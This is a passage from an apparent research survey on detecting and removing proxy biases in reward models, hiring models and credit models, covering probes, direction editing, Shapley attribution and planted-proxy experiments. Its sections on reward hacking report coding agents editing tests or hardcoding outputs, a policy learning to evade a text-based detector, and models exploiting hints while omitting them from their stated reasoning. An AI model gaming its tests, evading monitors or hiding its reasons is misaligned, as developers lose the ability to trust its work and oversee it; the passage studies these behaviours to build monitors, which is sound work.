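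A probe's failure to recover an attribute is also weak evidence that the representation doesn't encode it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the writer's race, sex or age from the classifier's representation. Training continued until the adversary did little better than chance. A new classifier trained on the same representation could still recover the attributes much of the time. The adversarial training had hidden the information from one adversary without removing it.

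Even when a model uses the attribute, removing it may not make the model fair in new settings. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, found that imaging models used demographic shortcuts and that correcting them reduced unfair errors on data like the training data. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new hospitals, although the models that encoded demographics least were often the fairest there. An auditor therefore has to measure errors wherever the model will be used, regardless of what a probe finds.

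### Length, hedging and position in reward models

Fein and colleagues used the difference-of-means method to correct the five reward models whose biases they had measured. They took activations from the final layer, at the last token of the answer. For length, they compared the padded and concise correct answers from their mathematics test. For uncertainty, they compared two versions of an answer, one stated directly and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They then removed the direction between the two group means and tested the models on other questions.

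The table gives accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one. The uncertainty penalty is how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when the correct answer is hedged, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise answers | Accuracy, padded answers: before → after | Uncertainty penalty: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
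| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The results are clearest for uncertainty, where one direction accounted for nearly the whole penalty in every model. Removing that direction revealed useful information that the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on those it got wrong.

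For length, the edit brought accuracy on padded answers close to accuracy on concise ones in most of the models, although the change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, probably because the edit removed a cue rather than damaging the model. DeBERTa had been choosing the correct answers because they were long, and without that cue it guessed, as it already did on concise answers.

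Results were mixed for position, meaning where the correct option appears in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

The edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, mean accuracy was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues also had each model pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, which is closer to how developers use reward models. The length edit raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models, which are more modern, changed by 0.2 points or less. Some of the same researchers have since found that correcting one bias can shift a policy towards others.

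Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another experiment, the researchers labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and measured how strongly each model's preference for high confidence correlated with getting the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had been more sensible to begin with. Subtracting only half of each component left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

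### Sycophancy and model style

The same method failed for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues defined as agreeing with an answer that the user suggests. Agreement is harmful when the user is wrong and the model could have identified the right answer, and helpful when the user is right and the model would otherwise have been wrong. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also reduced its helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, removing the direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced its helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

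This trade-off is expected if the models represent agreement but not whether it is justified. The researchers tested this by training linear classifiers to separate justified from unjustified agreement. The AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for classifiers separating long from short answers. A linear edit cannot remove one kind of agreement and keep the other if the activations barely distinguish them.

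Fein and colleagues also place model style among the biases that resist linear correction. They measured how typical each answer was of a given language model's writing, relative to nine others, and found that rewards were weakly correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength, and the strongest was 0.37, between one reward model's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But they did not test how removing a style direction changes the rewards, and their indirect evidence is weak. Linear classifiers detected style with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.54 in four of the five models, similar to the result for position, a bias they count as simple. Linear removal has therefore been shown to fail for sycophancy, but it is mostly untested for style.

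### Edits to features, neurons and the reward head

Three other methods from 2026 edit different parts of a reward model. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that they can switch off unwanted features without disturbing the rest.

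Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied this to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in plain text and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, set the top ten to zero, and converted the result back into ordinary activations. On the hardest part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the better answer is the plainer one, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points over six reward models. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers, which makes sense for something as superficial as Markdown. The conversion is imperfect, and even with no features set to zero, it changed a typical reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the layers they used.

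In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with five features (length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text) and fixed each of those neurons, under 2% of the total, at its median value. The effect on RM-Bench was small. On the hardest part, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. A simple length penalty raised the second model's accuracy on the hardest part to 59.6%, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% on the easy part, where the better answer is also the more stylish one. The neuron edit avoided this loss, perhaps partly because its overall effect was so small.

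Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changed only w, the weights in the final sum. For an attribute with direction C, the new weights are

w_new = w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C

If λ is 1 and C points the same way as p, this edit gives the same scores as removing p from the final activations, so it is closely related to Fein and colleagues' edit. Its main additions are learning how far to adjust the weights for each attribute and choosing which attributes to correct on each new dataset. The method makes this choice from the answers and their original scores, without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.9 on a third benchmark.

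Liu and colleagues also report less sycophancy in the answers of language models that they trained or selected with an edited reward model. They measured sycophancy differently from Fein and colleagues, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate how sycophantic the answers were, and these ratings could reflect needless praise. Fein and colleagues counted agreement with right and wrong answers. A model could flatter users less and still fail to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

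All these gains also depend on how the benchmarks pair style with quality. If the better answer is always the plainer one, any edit that reduces a reward model's sensitivity to style will improve its benchmark score, even if the edit overcorrects. Results on ordinary comparisons are therefore at least as important. Sun and colleagues report stable overall accuracy, and Liu and colleagues report similar answer quality after training.

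### Race and gender in hiring prompts

Fairness researchers have in turn adopted methods from work on language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were small, in line with earlier studies. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

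Wherever the added detail produced a gap, the gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the reverse among employers, but the reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained on Reddit data showed the same pattern. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of itself. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written justifications.

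They then removed the names and added a line to each CV stating an affiliation with a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. College was a redundant encoding of race, as postcode is in lending, so anonymising the CVs did not make the decisions independent of race.

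To correct this, the researchers found directions for race and gender from the difference between group averages, using a separate set of artificial examples. They did not set the component along each direction to zero, which had left some models unable to give a valid answer. Instead they moved it to the midpoint between the two groups:

v_new = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is an activation, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If White applicants averaged 12 along the race direction and Black applicants 10, every applicant would move to 11. Setting every applicant to zero would also remove the difference, but zero would be far from any value the model normally produces. The edit was made at every layer and to every token.

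Afterwards the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. The college result matters most for redundant encoding, because the race direction came from examples that did not involve these colleges, yet removing it largely removed the effect of college. This suggests that the models converted both kinds of clue into a shared representation of race, so one edit could handle a clue that nobody had listed. It also supports the view that the models were responding to race and not to the colleges' prestige or location, though Karvonen and Marks accept that a college signals several things at once.

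The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not apply it to the commercial models in which they had found similar gaps.

Related studies give partial support. Karvonen and Marks cite JobFair, a benchmark that also found bias against men, and a large study by An and colleagues that found gaps of only one or two points with job descriptions and locations included. The least favourable result comes from Nguyen and Tan (2025), who removed race-related information from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Bias fell by only about half, and the edit transferred poorly between prompt templates. Both their method and their models were different, so it is unclear which matters. A direction found with one prompt may not work with others.

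Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. As with name tests, equal interview rates for matched CVs do not show that the criteria themselves are fair.

### Probes for reward hacking

An auditor can name features such as length and race in advance. A more ambitious approach is to probe for reward hacking itself, in order to catch exploits that nobody has listed. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained one version of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. They tested the classifiers on new versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared the results with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. F1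 scores on these mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The F1 score combines the share of hacks caught with the share of detections that were correct, and its maximum is 1.

The labels weaken this design because they record which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. The classifier may therefore have learned any difference between the two versions, including style.

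*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested this kind of monitor on agents in a simulated household. The study added actions that let an agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. For agents based on Qwen, the monitor's activation scores predicted bad next actions with an AUC of only 0.565. For explicit exploits the AUC was 0.769, and flagging the riskiest 20% of steps would have caught 68% of them. But only about 25 steps in 1,000 led to an exploit, so for every 1,000 steps the monitor would flag 200 to catch 17 exploits.

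The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average activation, but the version trained on an even mixture chose exploits far more often, 45% of the time. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that activation shows a general tendency, and that whether the agent acts on it depends partly on what the situation allows. Adding the model's uncertainty and details of the situation to the activation score raised the AUC for predicting bad actions to 0.667.

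The most detailed results so far come from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an open model. Qwen3-8B could edit the tests in one setting and only its solution in the other. A language model judged 136,900 of the attempts for shortcuts, such as weakening a test or writing the expected outputs directly into the program. The other attempts had failed the visible tests without changing them, and the researchers applied a rule that labelled them all as free of shortcuts. A person, helped by a language model, checked 305 attempts and agreed with 97% of the labels.

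The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which shortcuts counted as positive examples. A shortcut can fail, for instance if an agent deletes one test but still fails another. For some probes, the only positive examples were successful exploits, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Where the agent could edit the tests, fewer than 3% of the shortcuts in the training data met this standard, so the rest counted as negative examples. The resulting probes had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65, and most ranked shortcut attempts below honest ones. Probes trained with all shortcut attempts as positive examples reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.998.

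The best monitor that needed no extra run of the model combined activations with simple features of the final files. On problems it had not seen, it caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest attempts. Because the prompts had told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", Jiang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts, keeping the threshold from the main test. The last two rows give the range over six activation-based detectors.

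| Prompt and setting | Attempts with a shortcut | Shortcuts caught | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, both settings (combined monitor) | 19.6% | 99% | 1% |
| Neutral prompt, agent cannot edit tests | 0.9% | 70–87% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Neutral prompt, agent can edit tests | 19.5% | 76–96% | 1.5–3.0% |

These are good results, though the 0.9% row is based on only 37 shortcuts. False alarms would matter more where hacking is rare. If the combined monitor were as accurate on real coding sessions, where Transluce found serious cases nearly 2% of the time, it would raise about 198 correct alarms and 98 false ones in 10,000 sessions, which reviewers could probably handle. But it is unclear how well the monitor would transfer to them, because all the problems came from one collection of programming contests and most of the experiments used one small model.

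A policy may also learn to evade a probe that developers use in training. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever their activation-based monitor detected a shortcut. With a strong penalty, shortcuts fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate. A weak penalty had almost no effect at first, because a detected shortcut could still earn more reward than an honest failure. When they instead trained against a detector based on the words in the code, the policy learned to write shortcuts with few comments, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation-based monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. Training lasted at most 360 steps, so the policy might learn to evade this monitor too in a longer run.

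### Whether an exploit is a concept like length or race

The probes could reach their high AUCs by detecting a few concrete actions, so the scores do not establish that they detect exploitation as such. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved changing them, and checking whether the test file had changed gave an AUC of 0.92. Over both settings, a classifier with 22 features of the final files reached 0.985, almost the same as the 0.987 of the best probe that used only activations recorded while the agent wrote its code. To test whether a probe detects more than these actions, one could train it with edited tests as the only shortcut and try it on agents that write the expected outputs into their solutions.

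Length is a property of the answer alone, but whether an action is an exploit depends on how it relates to the grader and to what the developer wanted. For example, some of Jiang and colleagues' problems include a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer, which every correct solution fails. The same edit to that test could be cheating or, if the user asked the agent to fix mistakes in the tests, an honest correction.

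In this respect an exploit is more like sycophancy than length. Agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong, and the reward models' activations barely separated harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Race is harder to define than length, as Kohler-Hausmann's objection to counterfactual tests showed. But an auditor can still build contrasting examples from names and colleges without first deciding whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, whereas labelling exploits requires that decision.

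Probing for the parts of an exploit separately may work better. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the grader will accept it, and its reasoning about exploits. A model that predicts a wrong solution will pass has detected an opportunity to cheat, whatever form the cheating would take. The paper tracks these assessments through training by showing every version of the model the same fixed solutions, so that a probe cannot succeed just by recognising what the latest version wrote.

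The purpose of finding the concept also differs. A hiring model doesn't need an applicant's race, so removing it is a reasonable goal even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate. A coding agent may need to recognise exploits to avoid them or report them to its developers. Wilhelm and Kao reduced cheating in some versions of their agents by subtracting a reward-hacking direction, but they treat this as an experiment, not a complete remedy. A probe for reward hacking is therefore more useful for detecting the behaviour than for deciding what to remove from the model.

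## Feature attribution and the reasons models give

A probe needs examples of the concept it looks for, so it cannot help an auditor who doesn't know which concept to look for. Feature attribution needs no such examples. It divides credit for a model's output among its inputs, and an auditor can check whether any objectionable input has a large share. But credit can be divided among correlated inputs in more than one reasonable way, and proxies are always correlated with what they stand in for.

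### Shapley values and an exact copy

The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the total rises when that player joins the team, taken over every order in which the players could join. In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the total. The total starts at the average prediction for everyone in the data, so the shares add up to the difference between one person's prediction and that average. Most people compute Shapley values with a tool called SHAP.

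A model cannot run with some of its features missing, so the method has to fill in the features that have not yet joined. There are two common ways to do this:

- The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, ignoring what it already knows about the person.
- The conditional version draws them only from people who match the person on the known features.

Suppose a model uses only X1, with f(X1, X2) = X1. X1 is 0 or 1 equally often, and X2 is a copy of X1. For a person with X1 = X2 = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the attribution divides a difference of 0.5 between the two features.

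| Known features | Prediction, interventional | Prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when X2 is added first. The interventional version still draws X1 at random, so the prediction stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, the value of X2 implies that X1 is 1, so the prediction rises to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the interventional version gives X1 all of the 0.5 and X2 nothing, while the conditional version gives each 0.25. If X2 matched X1 only 90% of the time, its conditional credit would be ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is 40% of the total even though the model does not use X2.

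*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses almost the same example to argue that the conditional version is misleading. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the opposite view, that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't read is useful because it can expose redlining. In practice, the conditional version has the drawback of needing a second model of how the features are related, while the interventional version runs the original model on combinations that may never occur, such as X1 = 0 with X2 = 1. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues reject it for risk management because the impossible combinations can produce implausibly large credits.

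*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional values and values that share credit among correlated features depends on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know what they could change to get a different decision, and changes guided by interventional values altered the model's predictions more effectively. In a biological dataset, the aim was to find which features really mattered. The model used as few inputs as possible, so it tended to ignore correlated ones, and the values that shared credit identified more of the true features.

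### Race and answer length

If a lender's model reads postcode and not race, the interventional version gives race no credit, however accurately postcode reveals it. Every case of redundant encoding would pass such an audit. The conditional version can include race as an extra feature, provided that the auditor has data on it. With postcode as the model's only input, an applicant's credit for race is

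½ × (average score in the applicant's racial group − average score overall)

An auditor could learn as much by comparing the groups' average scores. In Tschantz's terms, this is evidence of impact, but it does not show why the model uses postcode. Race would get some conditional credit through its correlation with commuting distance, even if long commutes were the real reason people quit.

For a reward model, the interventional version is usually the better choice. Suppose the model scores answers only on how much detail they contain, and longer answers tend to contain more. The conditional version would credit length, falsely suggesting that padding an answer would raise its score. If the model instead scored only length, the conditional version would credit detail and make the model look better than it is. In both cases, the interventional version credits only the feature the model uses.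 The unusual combinations of features it relies on are also less of a drawback here, because a policy in training may well start to produce long answers with little detail.

However, an ordinary reward model takes in words and has no separate inputs for length and detail. To calculate either kind of credit for length, a tester would have to write answers that vary length and detail independently, which has the same rewriting problems as counterfactual tests.

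### Credit that changes with retraining

When two inputs are nearly interchangeable, chance in training can decide which one a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. The proof assumes only that training can produce equally good models that rank the two features in opposite orders. If a proxy for race and an innocuous feature are highly correlated and about equally important, chance determines which one ranks higher in an audit of a single trained model. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions. Switching to conditional values does not help when the two features have equal effects.

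American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons for the decision. Income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so the same applicant might be told that their income was too low or that their debt was too high, depending on the random seed used to train the model. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting a tie when the features cannot be separated.

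This is good advice for judging a training procedure, but it matters less for judging a model already in use. If the deployed model relies on postcode, it is no defence that another training run would have relied on income, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes the values correctly for each model. It is unclear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. Two of the paper's experiments had a correlation of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 between the features' effects, but the order flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

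### Searching inside the model for a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method designed to find proxies. It examines the intermediate quantities a model computes on the way to its decision, because a model can build a proxy from inputs that look harmless.

A variation on one of their examples shows why this is necessary. A bank serves four equally common postcodes, two with only White residents and two with only Black residents. Half the people in each group have shown a strong interest in borrowing. The bank offers loans to interested people in the White postcodes and to uninterested people in the Black ones, who will mostly decline. Half of each group gets an offer, so comparing offer rates shows no difference. But the bank's program tests whether a postcode is White, and the decision depends on the result.

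The method measures two properties of every such expression. The first is its association with the protected attribute:

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the value of the expression and Z is the protected attribute. H(X|Z) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. Anyone who knows either a person's race or the result of the postcode test can work out the other, so the association is 1. Race can also be worked out from the full postcode, but knowing someone's race still leaves two possible postcodes. That is one bit of uncertainty out of a total of two, so the association is only 0.5. Because the method measures in both directions, it doesn't flag every input from which somebody could guess race.

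The second property, influence, is how often the decision changes when the auditor replaces the expression's value for one person with its value for another person chosen at random and leaves everything else alone. In the bank's program, the new value differs from the original half the time, and the decision reverses whenever it does, so the influence is 0.5.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Write the trained model as a program and list all the expressions in it.
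2. Calculate each expression's association and influence on a dataset that records the protected attribute.
3. Flag every expression whose association is at least ε and whose influence is at least δ, two thresholds that the auditor chooses.
4. Have a person decide whether each flagged use is acceptable, for instance as a business necessity.
5. Repair the unacceptable ones by replacing part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that costs the least accuracy, and then search again.

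Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, trained on about 48,000 records without gender. The search picked out the first test in the tree, which used relationship status, a feature whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place but greatly reduced its influence by replacing a later test on education with a constant.

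The thresholds matter because real associations can be small. In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the whole model's association with gender was 0.005, and that of its first test, on joblessness, was 0.020. The second is four times as strong but still very weak, and the method doesn't determine whether it should count. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might be able to justify using joblessness anyway.

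Size is the main obstacle to using the method on a large neural network. The network could be written as a program, but the program would be enormous, and the number of parts to test can grow exponentially. The search also considers one expression at a time, so it can miss a proxy made of many expressions that each have little influence, and neural networks often spread information this way. The directions that Karvonen and Marks edited in hiring models are a partial substitute, since they were associated with race or gender and changing them changed decisions. A developer could apply the same two tests to a length direction in a reward model. These tests only check directions that someone has already thought to look for, whereas the original search covers every expression in the program.

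### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check an attribution method by training a model to rely on a chosen feature and seeing whether the method finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as relying on the feature if adding it to other images produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

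One study tested four attribution methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. A perfect map for a tagged X-ray would highlight only the tag. The actual maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to this ideal, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore probably confirm it. No method reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

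The methods did much worse in two other situations. Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and no map of those images can highlight it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. For models trained without the tag, the similarity to the tag-only map was still 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs, so an auditor who relied on these maps would wrongly conclude that many models used the tag.

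Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. When the classifier relied on a spurious feature and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for the method that measures a model's dependence on a user-supplied concept and stayed at 3 for the other two.

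*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some methods may be effective. But a method that works when a developer is careless may fail when the developer is dishonest, because a developer can hide the proxy from a model's explanations while the model still uses it.

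### Why the credit can be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for some of these failures. Its results cover methods with two properties. First, the credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

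For a reasonably flexible class of models, a feature's credit on one example can provably take any value, whatever the model does near that example. Two simple lending models illustrate this. The first approves everybody who earns more than $20,000. For an applicant who earns $100,000, income gets positive credit because some people in the data earn less than $20,000, yet a moderate change in income would make no difference. The second model's score rises steadily with income. For an applicant with exactly the average income, income gets no credit, although any change in it would change the score. A test based only on a feature's credit may therefore do no better than guessing whether the model responds to that feature.

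The theorem covers the worst case for a single example. In the steadily rising model, averaging the size of the credit over many applicants would show clearly that income mattered. But the problem also appeared in ordinary networks when Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution could identify the features that most affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

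They propose instead changing the feature many times and watching the output, which amounts to an exhaustive counterfactual test. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too sharply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the test is practical for a short list of suspected features but not for every word in a long answer.

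### What attribution has recovered from reward models

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one example) to a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data. In one example, a user had written about feeling better when drunk. The preferred answer suggested breathing exercises and mindfulness, while in the rejected answer the assistant said it was glad the user was enjoying alcohol. The word "alcohol" received a SHAP value of +0.72 in the preferred answer and +0.14 in the rejected one. They conclude that the model responds to context and not to isolated keywords.

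That is plausible, but they inferred it from the word scores and did not test it by rewriting the answers. Word scores are also poorly suited to finding a preference for length, because the credit for padding would be spread thinly over all its words. In a separate experiment, they gave the model an answer's length as an extra input, which raised its AUC for predicting people's choices from 0.74 to 0.77. A toxicity score raised it to 0.80. These gains show that length and toxicity help predict people's preferences, but not whether the original model relied on them.

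Attribution can also divide a reward model's score among the model's internal parts. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed each part's contribution exactly, which is possible because the final activations are a sum of contributions from every layer and the score is a weighted sum of those activations. To check whether the contributions matched causal effects, Nadaf replaced each part's activations with those from the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed.

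The two measures disagreed. On one pair of answers, the last layer made the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, but swapping part of the first layer had the largest effect, at 30.3 points. Over 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, though these averages come from only three pairs of answers per model. The first layer's large effect is also unsurprising, because every later layer builds on it, so it does not show that the preference originates there. Still, even though the arithmetic of the contributions is exact, removing a part with a large contribution may not change the score.

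The same study measured how six concept directions affected the first model's score. Adding the confidence direction raised the score, and adding the hedging direction raised it almost as much. Confidence and hedging should be opposites, so the directions may represent something other than the concepts they are labeled with.

Developers can make the parts easier to interpret by designing the reward model around them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that runs its activations through a sparse autoencoder before scoring, so that developers can trace the score to individual features and change a feature's weight directly. The plain-language explanations that passed He and colleagues' rewriting checks are still easier to trust than word scores, which come with no such test.

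### Reasons in the model's own words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could be the most convenient kind of explanation, because an auditor could read it and look for a mention of race or of a plan to fool the grader. However, this method works only if the reasoning reports what determined the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the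 rates may not apply to current ones.

The same study also trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A developer who read only that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the reward hacking in those five settings.

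Hiring decisions have the same problem. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, even when they reasoned before deciding. Reading those reasons more carefully would not necessarily reveal the bias. Race can create a gap of 12 percentage points in interview rates by changing only 12 decisions in 100. Each of those may concern a borderline applicant for whom either decision is easy to defend, so the bias is visible only when someone compares many decisions.

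A model's reasoning sometimes reveals an exploit, as when an OpenAI model planned to make a checking function always return true. A model may struggle to carry out an exploit that takes several steps without writing some of them down, but it can slightly prefer one applicant without any intermediate steps. If so, reading the reasoning should detect elaborate reward hacking better than it detects biased hiring or simple hacks such as copying a hinted answer. An admission in the reasoning is useful evidence, but the lack of one means little until someone has changed the suspected cue and checked whether the answer changes.

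## Experiments that plant a known proxy in training

Methods for finding proxies are hard to score on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. If an auditor finds nothing, they may have missed a proxy, or there may have been none. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a proxy. They alter the training data so that a chosen feature predicts the right answer, check that the model has learned to use it, and then test whether a method finds or removes it. Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods this way with tags on X-rays. Experiments on language models have used planted proxies to test repairs to reward models and audits for hidden behaviour.

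### A planted phrase and a penalty

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a form of sycophancy in preference data. In each prompt, a user asked a question, suggested the correct answer and added "but I'm really not sure". They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time and at the start of the rejected answer the other 20%. A reward model could then predict most of the preferences just by rewarding the phrase.

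Their remedy adds a penalty to the reward model's training. The developer first sorts answers by the unwanted attribute, for instance into those with and without the phrase, or into 10 to 30 bands of length. Training then minimises

−log P(rater's choice) + λ × Σ D(scores in band m, scores in band n)

The sum covers every pair of bands, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. It compares whole distributions, so the penalty can remain even when short and long answers have the same average score.

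The penalty comes in two versions. The overall version compares all the answers in each band, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. The split version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. This pushes the model towards equalised odds, with the rater's choice as the outcome.

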